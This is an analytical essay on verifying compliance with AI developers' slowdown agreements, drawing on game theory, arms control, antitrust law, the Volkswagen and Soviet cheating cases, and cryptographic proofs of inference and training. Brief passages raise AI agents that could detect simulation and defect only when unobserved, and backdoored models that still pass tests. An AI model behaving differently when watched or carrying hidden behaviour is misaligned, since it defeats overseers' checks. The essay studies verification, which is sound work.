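Arms control ran into the same difficulty long before AI. States keep paying for weapons even when both sides could save money by agreeing to have fewer. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this is because each side needs enough monitoring to be sure the other is complying, but that much monitoring may show an enemy where and how to attack. An agreement is possible only if some level of monitoring is enough for the inspector and tolerable for the inspected, and often no such level exists.

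Coe and Vaynman found evidence of this in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. Iraq had reason to fear that what inspectors learned about its weapons sites and security services would help the United States strike them. American and British aircraft did bomb Iraq in December 1998, soon after the inspectors left.

The same trade-off appeared in the dilemma between A and B. The risk to shared code raised the threshold for *r* − *s* (how much more likely B is to cooperate if A does) from one half to two thirds. In that example, a partner that raced ahead with the code gained 1 and the other side lost 1. If the gain and loss are each *L* instead, the threshold is (1 + *L*)/(2 + *L*), or five sixths when *L* is 4.

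Suppose that full access to code and weights would raise *r* − *s* to 0.8 but put *L* at 4. The threshold would then be about 0.83, so A should defect. A reliable count of B's chips might raise *r* − *s* to only 0.6, but if it exposes nothing useful, the threshold is 0.5 and A should cooperate. The numbers are made up, but the example illustrates why partners should look for the least revealing evidence that would still expose a breach.

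Sharing weights exposes an AI developer more than an arms inspection exposes a state, because a copy of the weights is as good as the original. An inspector who sees a missile learns where it is but still has to build his own. The consequences of giving away too much are usually less severe for a company, which loses money, than for a state, which may lose a war. This difference in severity largely disappears when the developers are in rival countries.

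Companies already seem to weigh the benefits of sharing against the security risks. The South Korean broadcaster SBS reported that, before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a contract to test each other's models. Under the reported draft, each company would access only the other's commercially available models, through the ordinary API, and would not keep the other's data.

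### Trade secrets and export controls

A developer that shares its code and weights can also lose trade secret protection. In American law, information is a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Publishing code ends the protection. Showing it to a few people under a confidentiality contract does not necessarily end it, but the owner may later have to prove in court what it showed and to whom. The recipient also takes a risk, because engineers who read a rival's code and later invent something similar may struggle to show that they thought of it themselves. A careful company would keep its inspectors away from its own research teams, so some of its best engineers could not serve as inspectors.

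Export law can stop an exchange. The United States can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen as an export, even inside an American office, so an inspector's nationality may matter. The rules for AI models have also changed abruptly. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the largest closed models, and the Trump administration abandoned it that May, before companies had to comply.

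*June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models that month. The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to revisit the decision. A developer that promised a foreign partner regular access to its models could therefore be unable to keep that promise, and the partner might not be able to tell a legal obstacle from an excuse.

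### Antitrust

Antitrust law can also forbid the agreement that the sharing is meant to support. Under the Sherman Act, American courts judge most cooperation between competitors by weighing its benefits against its harms, but they treat a few practices, including bare agreements to restrict output, as illegal whatever the reason. If a court treated an agreement to slow down as one of these practices, Holland & Knight thinks a safety justification would probably not save it. A court would view a promise to fund safety research jointly very differently if each company still set its own schedule.

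On September 18, 2026, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini filed a proposed class action in California against OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They claim that the companies agreed to slow down when Amodei published his essay on September 12 and the heads of the other three publicly supported it the same day. They also claim that a slower pace makes their subscriptions less valuable. They cite the July statement by AI company employees as an early sign of coordination. Their complaint is about the companies agreeing to slow down together, and they don't object to a company doing so alone.

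A court would have to decide whether an essay and some approving replies amount to an agreement. A signed pact with mutual inspection would leave much less doubt that one exists. Through the inspections, competitors would also learn each other's costs and plans, which they could use to collude on other things.

Companies disagree about how much legal protection they need. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said its current safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't need one. But *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

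Some lawmakers, regulators and smaller companies suspect that the requested antitrust exemption would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, said that legitimate work on safety and security needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. The Manhattan Institute proposes requiring companies that want antitrust protection to release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent checks of the risks.

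Developers have little official guidance on what antitrust law lets them share. The government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*. The nearest model is a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity, which Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* examines. It reassured companies that they could exchange technical details of threats, but not prices, output, costs or strategic plans. That reassurance would probably cover a report of an attempted theft of weights. It probably would not cover the training records that a partner would need to check a pacing agreement, since they reveal what a company spends and what it plans to release.

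A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff makes a similar distinction. It would let AI companies share information about loss of control of AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Companies that wanted to inspect each other's training runs to enforce a common speed limit would probably still need separate permission. The Justice Department can review a planned collaboration in advance and say whether it would challenge the plan, but that would not stop subscribers from suing.

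## When does it pay a developer to deceive its partners?

A developer that opens its files risks theft, and the partner that reads them risks being fooled. A developer can deceive an inspector in four main ways:

- It shows code or weights that it doesn't run.
- It shows genuine files but leaves some out, such as the filters around a model or the records of one training run.
- It complies during the inspection and stops when the inspection ends.
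- It is truthful about one project and runs another in secret.

A developer that shows its partners false code has to keep that code consistent with what customers see, and if a partner finds a mismatch, the false file is evidence against the developer. An omission is easier to pass off as an oversight, as when Huawei's headquarters sent British inspectors only the code for features that British operators had bought. A developer that complies only during inspections needs to know when someone is watching. A developer that runs a secret project needs chips, electricity and people who keep quiet, but every file it shows its partners can be genuine.

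### Breaking a promise in the open

A developer that publicly withdraws a promise isn't deceiving anyone about what it will do next. Anthropic did this in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Since 2023, the policy had implied that the company would pause if it could not keep the risks of its models acceptable, and the new version dropped that pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cites a collective action problem, in which the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on. In an accompanying post, Anthropic (2026) added that its tests often could not determine whether a model had crossed a danger threshold.

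A strict promise can give a developer a motive to deceive. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund report that Anthropic's old pledge gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. They also report that a footnote let Anthropic relax its safeguards if competitors didn't match them. They say the company let people believe the pledge was binding, and that some now trust the company less. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, considered it more honest to break the commitments officially than silently later.

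An open withdrawal also lets partners respond. In the dilemma between A and B, B can match a defection it sees, so A's choice still affects B's. But if partners punish an open withdrawal as harshly as secret cheating, a developer that wants to leave has less reason to say so.

### The detection threshold

Suppose a developer cheats in secret while its partner keeps the agreement. Let *f* be the chance that it goes undetected, in which case it gets the lone defector's payoff, *T*. If its partner finds out, the agreement collapses and both get the mutual-defection payoff, *P*. Honest cooperation is worth *R*. Cheating then pays when *fT* + (1 − *f*)*P* is greater than *R*, which means when

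*f* > (*R* − *P*)/(*T* − *P*).

With payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, the threshold is one half. The table shows how it changes with a larger prize or with a penalty on top of *P* for a developer that is caught.

| Payoff from undetected cheating | Penalty if caught | Cheating pays if *f* exceeds | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1/2 | 50% |
| 10 | 0 | 1/9 | 89% |
| 10 | 5 | 3/7 | 57% |
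| 100 | 0 | 1/99 | 99% |

A large prize makes an agreement much harder to police because the reward for cheating grows with the prize, while honest cooperation is still worth only 1 more than an open race. If developers believe that the winner will dominate the industry for good, even a very reliable inspection may not deter them from cheating.

Penalties help, but they have to grow with the prize. To keep the threshold at one half, the penalty must be 7 when the prize is 10, and 97 when it is 100. A developer may be unable to pay that much, or may by then have too large a lead for anyone to punish it. Heavy penalties also put honest developers at risk. If inspectors wrongly accuse an honest developer 5% of the time and the penalty is 97, its expected payoff is 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 96, or −2.9, which is worse than having no agreement.

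This model treats cheating as a single act with a fixed chance of discovery, but a real secret project takes time. With a 5% risk of exposure each month, a project has a 54% chance of staying hidden for one year and a 29% chance of staying hidden for two. If the prize is 3, cheating is worthwhile only if the project can finish within about 13 months, but if the prize is 10, it is still worthwhile for a project that takes three and a half years.

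The model also assumes that a developer caught cheating loses everything it gained. In practice, its engineers still know what they learned. If exposure leaves the developer with 1.5 instead of 1, the original threshold falls from one half to one third.

Suspicion also lowers the threshold. If A thinks there is a one in five chance that B is already cheating and will escape detection, honesty gives A a payoff of 2 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, and the threshold falls to three eighths. If A puts that chance at one in two, cheating is the better choice for A whenever A has any chance of escaping detection. An agreement can therefore fail because each side expects the other to cheat, even if neither has done so.

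### Why rivals misrepresent what they know

It would be much easier for developers to ask each other how far they have got than to carry out inspections. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explained why states can't rely on such answers. War is costly, so some settlement should leave both sides better off than fighting. If two states are dividing $100 and a war would cost each of them $20, a state that is certain to win should still accept $80. But if both are certain they would win, they will demand a total of $160, which is more than the $100 available.

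The states could correct this mistake by telling each other what they know, so ignorance alone doesn't explain the war. Fearon argues that each has reason to misrepresent its position. A state may exaggerate its strength to get better terms, or hide it because disclosure would make it vulnerable. Suppose A would demand less if B said it was ready to fight. B would then say so whether or not it was true, so A would learn nothing.

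Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put his side's chances at about even. Japan knew more about both armies, but the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts. Revealing Japan's plan of attack would have made the plan less likely to work.

AI developers have similarly mixed motives. In talks about dividing a cap on computing power, a developer might exaggerate its abilities to claim a larger share. If the agreement restricts dangerous abilities, it would prefer to understate them. A partner doesn't always know whether the developer is exaggerating or understating, so it can't just correct for boasting. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's account to states and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one of them develops superintelligence.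 It gives even more weight to Fearon's other explanation, that states can't bind themselves to keep a deal.

Anthropic's revised policy could reward this kind of misrepresentation. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it promises to delay its own as needed to contain catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors have contained the risk, it promises to delay until its precautions match theirs. A rival could therefore slow Anthropic down by hiding its own progress or exaggerating its safety measures. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions hold.

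Fearon argues that a signal is informative only if it is burdensome enough to deter a less serious sender. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that in November 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and began moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei called the delay substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. A developer determined to win above all else would be reluctant to give up that time, so rivals learn more from the delay than they would from a promise.

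Outsiders can't easily confirm when a developer would have started training without a pause. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Scripps News) describes a measure that would be even harder to check: Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new model for research on later ones. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. If investors reward a pause, it costs the developer less and is weaker evidence of sincerity.

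### Disclosure with conditions attached

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) shows why a player may refuse to prove its claims, even though proof seems to be the obvious remedy for exaggeration. In the paper's example, country 1 proposes a division of territory, and country 2 can accept it or fight. Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is strong or weak. Country 2 also has a vulnerable spot in one of two places, and anyone who inspected its army would learn which. Without that knowledge, country 1 won't attack, because it might attack the wrong place.

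Suppose the territory is worth 100, each side loses 10 by fighting, and country 2 wins 70% of the time with a strong army and 30% with a weak one. Country 2 then expects 60 from war if it is strong and 20 if it is weak. If country 1 thinks the army is probably weak, it does best to offer 20, and a strong country 2 will fight. A strong country 2 could avoid the war by letting inspectors in. It keeps them out because country 1 would then offer only 60, which is no more than country 2 expects from fighting, and would also know where to strike.

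Conditional disclosure solves this problem. Each side adopts a rule that can read the other side's rule before revealing anything. Country 2's rule might admit inspectors only if country 1's rule commits country 1 to offering 65 and not exploiting the weak point. Country 2 then gets 65 instead of 60, and country 1 gets 35 instead of the 20 it would expect from a war with a strong opponent.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for such rules. Players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each of them at least a floor. A player's floor is the payoff it could expect, given its own private information, if the others shared theirs only with each other and punished that player as harshly as they could. The theorem covers efficient outcomes that meet every player's floor. An outcome is efficient if no player could do better without another doing worse. Without verifiable disclosure,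 an agreement must also make lying unprofitable, which can rule out efficient outcomes.

The result rests on strong assumptions:

- A player can withhold private information but cannot fake it.
- Each player's rule really controls what it does and discloses, and the other players' rules can respond to it.
- The players start with the same estimate of how likely each possible situation is.
- They can coordinate using a random signal that all of them trust.

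DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither today's institutions nor today's AI systems meet the standard of transparency and commitment this requires. The theorem shows what AI developers could gain from solving the problem of code identity, but it doesn't help them solve it, because the model assumes that nobody can show false code.

They also describe programs that could play this way by simulating one another, as Oesterheld's program does. A cheat can gain a little because the programs sometimes cooperate without checking. If they do so 1% of the time, the gain is at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game. The programs must also be unable to detect whether they are in a simulation, since a program that could might cooperate in simulation and defect in the real game.

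Reading a rival's program may reveal private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping that information in a separate module, or letting copies of the AI agents inspect each other inside a sealed box. If a copy tried to send out anything that another agent had refused to disclose, the box would delete its contents.

### When silence is informative

If proof is easy to provide and everyone knows that every developer can provide it, partners can draw conclusions from a refusal. Suppose developers have used 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of an agreed computing limit, and each wants its partners to think it has used little. The developer at 20% publishes its proof. Partners now know that a silent developer has used at least 40%, so the developer at 40% gains by publishing too. The same reasoning applies at 60% and 80%, in a process economists call unravelling. Only the developer at 100%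 has nothing to gain by publishing, and its partners can infer its usage from its silence.

It stops if partners aren't sure that a silent developer has any proof to give, or if disclosure is expensive. It can also stop when the proof reveals something else, like the weak point in the example. All three conditions apply to AI developers today. A developer might refuse an inspection because its records are a mess, because its lawyers fear an antitrust suit, or because the files contain a valuable training method.

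A refusal to prove compliance reveals more when honest developers rarely refuse. Suppose a partner thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer is cheating, and that a cheat would always refuse. If honest developers refuse 30% of the time, a refusal raises the partner's estimate to 27%. If a safer method of proof cuts honest refusals to 2%, a refusal raises the estimate to 85%. A cheap and private way to prove compliance would therefore expose some cheats without an inspection.

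Being able to prove something can be a disadvantage. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies cases in which one side has evidence and the other, once it learns the truth, can push the first down to the worst terms it would accept. In some equilibria, the side with the evidence is worse off than if it could not disclose anything. An honest developer may therefore oppose better verification tools if it expects partners to demand proof and then use what they learn against it.

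### Volkswagen's test mode

Volkswagen's diesel cars met emissions limits only while they were being tested. The US Environmental Protection Agency explained how in a notice of violation on September 18, 2015, which covered about 482,000 cars sold in the United States since the 2009 model year. Software in the cars recognised an official emissions test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. It ran the pollution controls fully during a test but weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

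Regulators had tested these models before approving them, and more tests of the same kind would have given the same result. In 2013, a small team at West Virginia University fitted portable equipment to a few diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Its results, published in May 2014, made the regulators suspicious, but Volkswagen offered technical excuses for more than a year. In its 2017 plea agreement, the company admitted that it had used a software update, supposedly an improvement, to make its cars better at recognising tests. It also admitted that an employee had revealed the cheating to California's regulators in August 2015, against his superiors' instructions.

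An AI developer could deceive inspectors by giving the approved model only to their accounts. To catch this, inspectors would need to test the model that ordinary users receive.

Volkswagen paid a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion, and the emissions scandal cost it far more in total. The prospect of such losses had not deterred it, perhaps because its managers thought they were unlikely to be caught.

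### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972, and it took effect in 1975. The treaty does not provide for inspections. A country that suspects a breach can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet government expanded its programme around the time the treaty took effect. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, an organisation that presented itself as a civilian producer of medicines. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but had no right to inspect the site.

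Outsiders learned how large the programme was mainly from people who left it, such as Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes and defected to Britain in 1989. In a 1992 declaration to the United Nations, Russia acknowledged that an offensive programme had continued until March of that year, about 17 years after the treaty took effect.

With no inspections, the Soviet government could expect that it would probably escape detection and face little punishment if caught. Suspicion probably contributed too. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues believed the United States was secretly continuing its own programme, which it had ended. The case is a warning for any AI pause agreement that relies on declarations. But a state that controls its borders and press can keep a secret more easily than a company whose staff can resign and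 join a rival.

### Reasons to stay honest

Developers deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cheating less attractive. Suppose that after every round there is a 90% chance of another, that a cheat can win the prize again each time, and that partners who discover cheating never cooperate again. With a prize of 10, the threshold rises from one ninth to five ninths, so inspectors would need to catch only 44% of cheating in each round, compared with 89% if the game is played once.

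The prospect of future dealings deters deception only if the victim survives to respond. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Future dealings can't restrain them, because whoever is shot can't retaliate. Developers would be in much the same position if a secret project could win the race outright.

A developer can also gain credibility by repeatedly keeping its word, as noted in the Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda. The distrust that followed Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge suggests that AI companies have reputations to lose. But a developer that plans to cheat can keep many small promises before it breaks a large one, so a good record is weaker evidence when the stakes suddenly rise.

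Secrets are also hard to keep in an industry where people often change employers. If each of 100 people on a hidden project has a 1% chance of exposing it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that someone does is 63%. With 300 people, it is 95%. Whistleblower schemes could raise these figures. However, a developer could divide up the work so that few people understood its purpose, or give more of it to AI systems. Companies also have legitimate reasons to tell fewer people. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* used to promise to show unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance. In July 2026, Anthropic changed this to at least 200 employees, citing the need to protect highly sensitive information.

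Finally, a developer that cheats can be harmed by its own accident. Suppose a secret project would win a prize worth 10 but has a 20% chance of causing an accident that would bring the developer a loss of 40. The project's expected value is then only 2. The developer could get that much by cooperating honestly, so it gains nothing by cheating, even if it is certain to escape detection. But this deters only a developer that believes in the danger. One that trusts its own precautions will estimate a much lower risk, and it may ignore any harm to other people.

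## Can cryptography prove compliance without revealing the model?

If a developer could prove that it was keeping an agreement without showing anyone its code or weights, it would have few honest reasons to refuse verification. Cryptographers have known since the 1980s that such proofs are possible. They can now produce them for the answers of very large language models, though doing so takes a lot of computation. They cannot yet produce them for the large training runs that a pacing agreement would limit.

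### Sealing the file

The simplest tool is a cryptographic commitment. A developer could commit to a set of weights like this:

1. It picks a long random number and attaches it to the weights.
2. It computes the hash of the two together and publishes that.
3. Later, it opens the commitment by handing over the weights and the random number.
4. The recipient recomputes the hash and checks that it matches the published one.

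A commitment is binding if the developer cannot feasibly find different weights that give the same hash, and hiding if outsiders can learn nothing about the weights from the published value. The random number makes the commitment hiding. If a developer committed to the number of chips it uses by publishing a plain hash of that number, a rival could hash every number up to a million in about a second and see which one matches. Adding a long random number before hashing creates far too many combinations to try. Weights are too long to guess, but a rival could still use a plain hash to confirm a suspicion, such as that a supposedly new model is an exact copy of a public one.

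A developer can also commit to many pieces at once, such as the layers of a model or the saved copies from a training run, and reveal only one of them. It hashes each piece, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one value is left, which creates a structure called a Merkle tree. To show that one piece belongs to a tree of a million, the developer reveals that piece and about twenty hashes.

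A cryptographic commitment proves only that a file has not changed since the developer sealed it. The file could contain random noise, or a model that no customer has used. A developer could commit to two models and later open whichever suited it, unless the agreement allowed only one. Opening a commitment also reveals the contents, which is what the developer wanted to avoid.

### Proving without showing

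A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about a secret is true and reveals nothing else about the secret. The physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak explained the idea with marbles in 2014. Alice has two cups with the same number of marbles in each, at most 100, and wants to prove to Bob that the numbers are equal without revealing them. Out of Bob's sight, she puts enough marbles in each of two buckets to make 100 when a cup is added. If each cup holds 30, she puts 70 in each bucket. Bob decides which cup goes into which bucket, Alice empties them in, and Bob counts the marbles. Each bucket holds 100 regardless of how many marbles were in each cup, so Bob learns only that the cups matched.

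If the cups held 30 and 31, Alice could prepare buckets of 70 and 69, but both totals would come to 100 only if Bob happened to pair the cups and buckets as she had planned. He would catch her half the time. After ten rounds with fresh buckets, the chance that Bob has not caught a false claim is 1 in 1,024.

Proofs about computer programs also depend on a random challenge that the prover can't predict. Most of a language model's computation is multiplying large tables of numbers. If a developer claims that table A times table B gives table C, a partner can check this without repeating the multiplication. The partner picks a random column of numbers *r*, multiplies B by *r* and A by the result, and compares the answer with C times *r*. If the tables have 10,000 rows and columns, the full multiplication takes about a trillion steps and the check about 300 million. When the arithmetic uses remainders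 after division by a prime number near 2 billion, as in some recent proof systems, a wrong C passes with probability at most about one in 2 billion.

This check still requires the partner to see all three tables. In a zero-knowledge proof, the developer commits to the weights and the intermediate results, then answers random challenges about the committed numbers, masking its answers so that they reveal nothing about those numbers. Producing the proof takes far more computation than the original calculation, and checking it takes much less.

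Many systems derive the challenge from a hash of the commitment, so that anyone can check the proof later without contacting the developer. But a dishonest developer can retry in private until it gets a challenge it can pass, so each attempt must have an extremely small chance of success.

### Three claims about a model

Partners might want proof that a committed model gave a particular answer, got a particular score on a test, or came from a particular training procedure.

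A cryptographic proof that an answer came from particular weights would replace the statistical tests that compare a service with a trusted copy of the weights, and nobody outside would need a copy. In the form used in *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), the proof shows that the output equals a fixed function of the weights, the prompt and a random seed that the developer did not choose. The partner checks the proof against a published commitment to the weights.

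A developer can prove a test score by proving that its model produced each answer and that the answers were marked correctly. Partners would then know that the model behind the published commitment earned the score, and similar proofs for later answers to customers would show that the same model produced them. The proof does not correct any weakness in the test, so a model with a hidden behaviour or an undetectable backdoor can still earn a genuine score.

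A proof of training would cover how much computation a run used and which data went into it, neither of which the finished weights reveal.

### The price of proving an answer

Until recently, proofs of inference were far too slow for the leading models. zkLLM, a 2024 system, took 388 seconds to prove one inference by a 7-billion-weight Llama model, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites a 2025 preprint that gives 150 seconds per token for an 8-billion-weight model on a single processor core. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues judged that the overheads were still enormous and that such proofs did not keep a model's architecture confidential.

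Anthropic released a much faster prototype, FlashProve, in November 2026. It proves that answers came from Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses about 17 billion of them for each token. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second on a single H100 graphics processor. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in 17 seconds. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes, and the commitment lasts for roughly 16 million requests.

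| System | Model | Text covered | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | one inference | 388 seconds |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | 1,000 tokens | 14.3 hours |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | 1,024 tokens | about 9 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds |

The figure for VerInf, an earlier system, comes from Anthropic's report, as cited in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). The figure for FlashProve is an average over batches of requests. By default, FlashProve's proofs check only one token of the reply, but Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that checking every token made no measurable difference to the speed. The systems ran on different hardware and prove slightly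 different things, so the table is only a rough guide.

The 2025 judgement therefore looks dated on computing time. FlashProve still needs about 72 to 94 times as much graphics-processor time as ordinary software running the same model, but earlier systems needed far more. The other half of the judgement still holds, because FlashProve hides the model's weights but not its architecture.

At that overhead, no company would prove every answer, but partners only need proofs for a random sample. If they pick one answer in a thousand, after the developer has replied, the overhead falls to about 7%. If a developer sent a tenth of its requests to an undeclared model, which is enough to weaken the statistical tests badly, thirty randomly chosen proofs would have a 96% chance of exposing it. Proving test scores is also practical. A thousand questions of 1,000 tokens each would take FlashProve about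 two and a half hours on one H100, and a multiple-choice test needs only one proved token per question. Long tasks, in which a model works for hours with tools, far exceed FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens.

### The model that runs and the model in the proof

This sampling scheme works only if an honest developer can always produce the proof, and at present it usually can't. A proof needs a function that gives exactly one result, but ordinary software can give different results because of rounding, so FlashProve and Sable both replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. Ticong reports that Anthropic compared 192 replies from ordinary software with the whole-number version of the same model, and none of the replies matched the whole-number version's preferred token at every position. A partner that treated each mismatch as cheating would therefore accuse every developer,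 including honest ones.

A developer could avoid this by serving customers the whole-number version, which Solberg built software to do. With one request at a time, the software ran about as fast as a standard 8-bit version of the model, and with 32 at once it produced tokens at 79% of that version's speed. The whole-number version of Qwen2.5 had the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. The whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. A developer might accept these differences for the sake of an agreement, though companies compete over gaps of this size.

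Sable's proofs also aren't zero-knowledge, which is a more basic drawback for this purpose. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, and recommends Sable for open-weight models.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) leaves the developer's software unchanged. The developer commits to a record of the computation, then proves that randomly chosen blocks match the correct result to within rounding error. If a fraction *σ* of the computation is wrong, *k* checks catch it with probability 1 − (1 − *σ*)^*k*. With the default settings, though, a developer can skip just under half of the computation in every answer and still pass.

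Each pool of computation needs 105 checks, which is surprisingly many for such a loose standard. Forty checks would leave a cheat less than one chance in a trillion on a single attempt, but Song allows for a cheat that privately makes 2⁶⁴ attempts, so each attempt must have almost no chance of success. To catch cheating that affects only a tenth of the computation, each pool needs 691 checks. A partner could use far fewer checks if it picked the blocks itself after the developer had committed to them.

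Song is an independent researcher, and the largest model with a complete set of timings in the preprint has only 0.6 billion weights, so the design needs more testing. But the preprint includes a useful warning about whole-number models. If an honest developer sometimes fails to produce a proof, and the failures depend on numbers inside the model, the pattern of failures leaks information about the model. Anthropic gives a similar warning about the time a proof takes, according to Infobae.

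Other methods need less computation because they prove only part of the calculation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves randomly chosen layers and has done so for a 70-billion-weight model in a single run. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* commits to a whole inference in 5.8 milliseconds, then opens a few random paths through the network. But the developer has to reveal the weights along those paths, so repeated checks would gradually expose the model.

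### Proofs of training

Training is much harder to prove. It repeats a more complicated calculation over trillions of tokens, each step depends on the one before, and much of it is random, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out. The published results mostly concern tiny networks. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) reports that VeriML took 16.7 seconds to prove 1.5 seconds of training on a small image classifier. Another system, zkDL, proved each update in under a second for a network with 10 million weights, but Llama 4 Maverick has 40,000 times as many.

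*zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes its method as a proof of training for large language models and covers models with up to 13 billion weights. The largest challenge it timed, 512 tokens, took between 15.7 and 130.6 seconds to prove, plus roughly two minutes per billion weights for the commitment. However, the timed operations are those of running a model over a piece of text. Proving them can establish how well the finished model predicts that text, but it doesn't prove the millions of updates that produced the model.

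Even if someone managed to prove training at the same 70-fold overhead that FlashProve needs for inference, proving a $100 million run would cost $7 billion. A developer might pay a few per cent extra to show that it had kept a promise, but not 70 times the cost of the run.

*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability* notes that proofs of training reveal the training process, which is often a trade secret, because the rules for checking the proof contain it. This is a serious problem between rivals, since a developer would have to publish its training method to keep its weights secret.

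Cryptographic proofs may be most promising for answering narrow questions. In a design called ZkAudit, the developer cryptographically commits to its data and weights and proves once that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can later ask for the result of any calculation on the committed files, such as how many documents describe a certain pathogen, without seeing the files. But this still depends on the initial proof, which takes a lot of computation.

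### Re-running a random sample

A cheaper method dispenses with the proof and has someone repeat part of the training. It works roughly as follows:

1. Before training, the developer commits to its code, its data in the order of use, and the seed for its random numbers.
2. During training, it regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and everything else needed to resume the run, and commits to each one.
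3. The verifier picks some of the segments between checkpoints at random.
4. For each chosen segment, the developer opens the starting checkpoint, the data and the final checkpoint.
5. The verifier runs the code on that data and checks that it ends up at the final checkpoint, allowing for rounding.

The verifier also checks that the first checkpoint consists of random numbers generated from the agreed seed. Otherwise, a developer could start from a model it had already trained in secret.

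If 1% of the segments are false, one random check misses them with probability 0.99. The probability that 300 independent checks all miss them is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The number of checks needed does not depend on the length of the run. If the developer divides the run into 10,000 segments, re-running 300 of them takes about 3% of the original computation. A partner can run more checks when the developer has more to gain from cheating. In the earlier model of secret cheating, a prize of 3 required a detection rate of 50%, which takes 69 checks, and a prize of 100 required 99%, which takes 459.

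The developer must commit to its checkpoints before it learns which segments the verifier will pick. At 12 bytes per weight, 10,000 checkpoints of a trillion-weight model would fill 120,000 terabytes. The developer needn't store them all until the end if the verifier picks segments at random soon after each commitment, because it can then delete the checkpoints it doesn't need.

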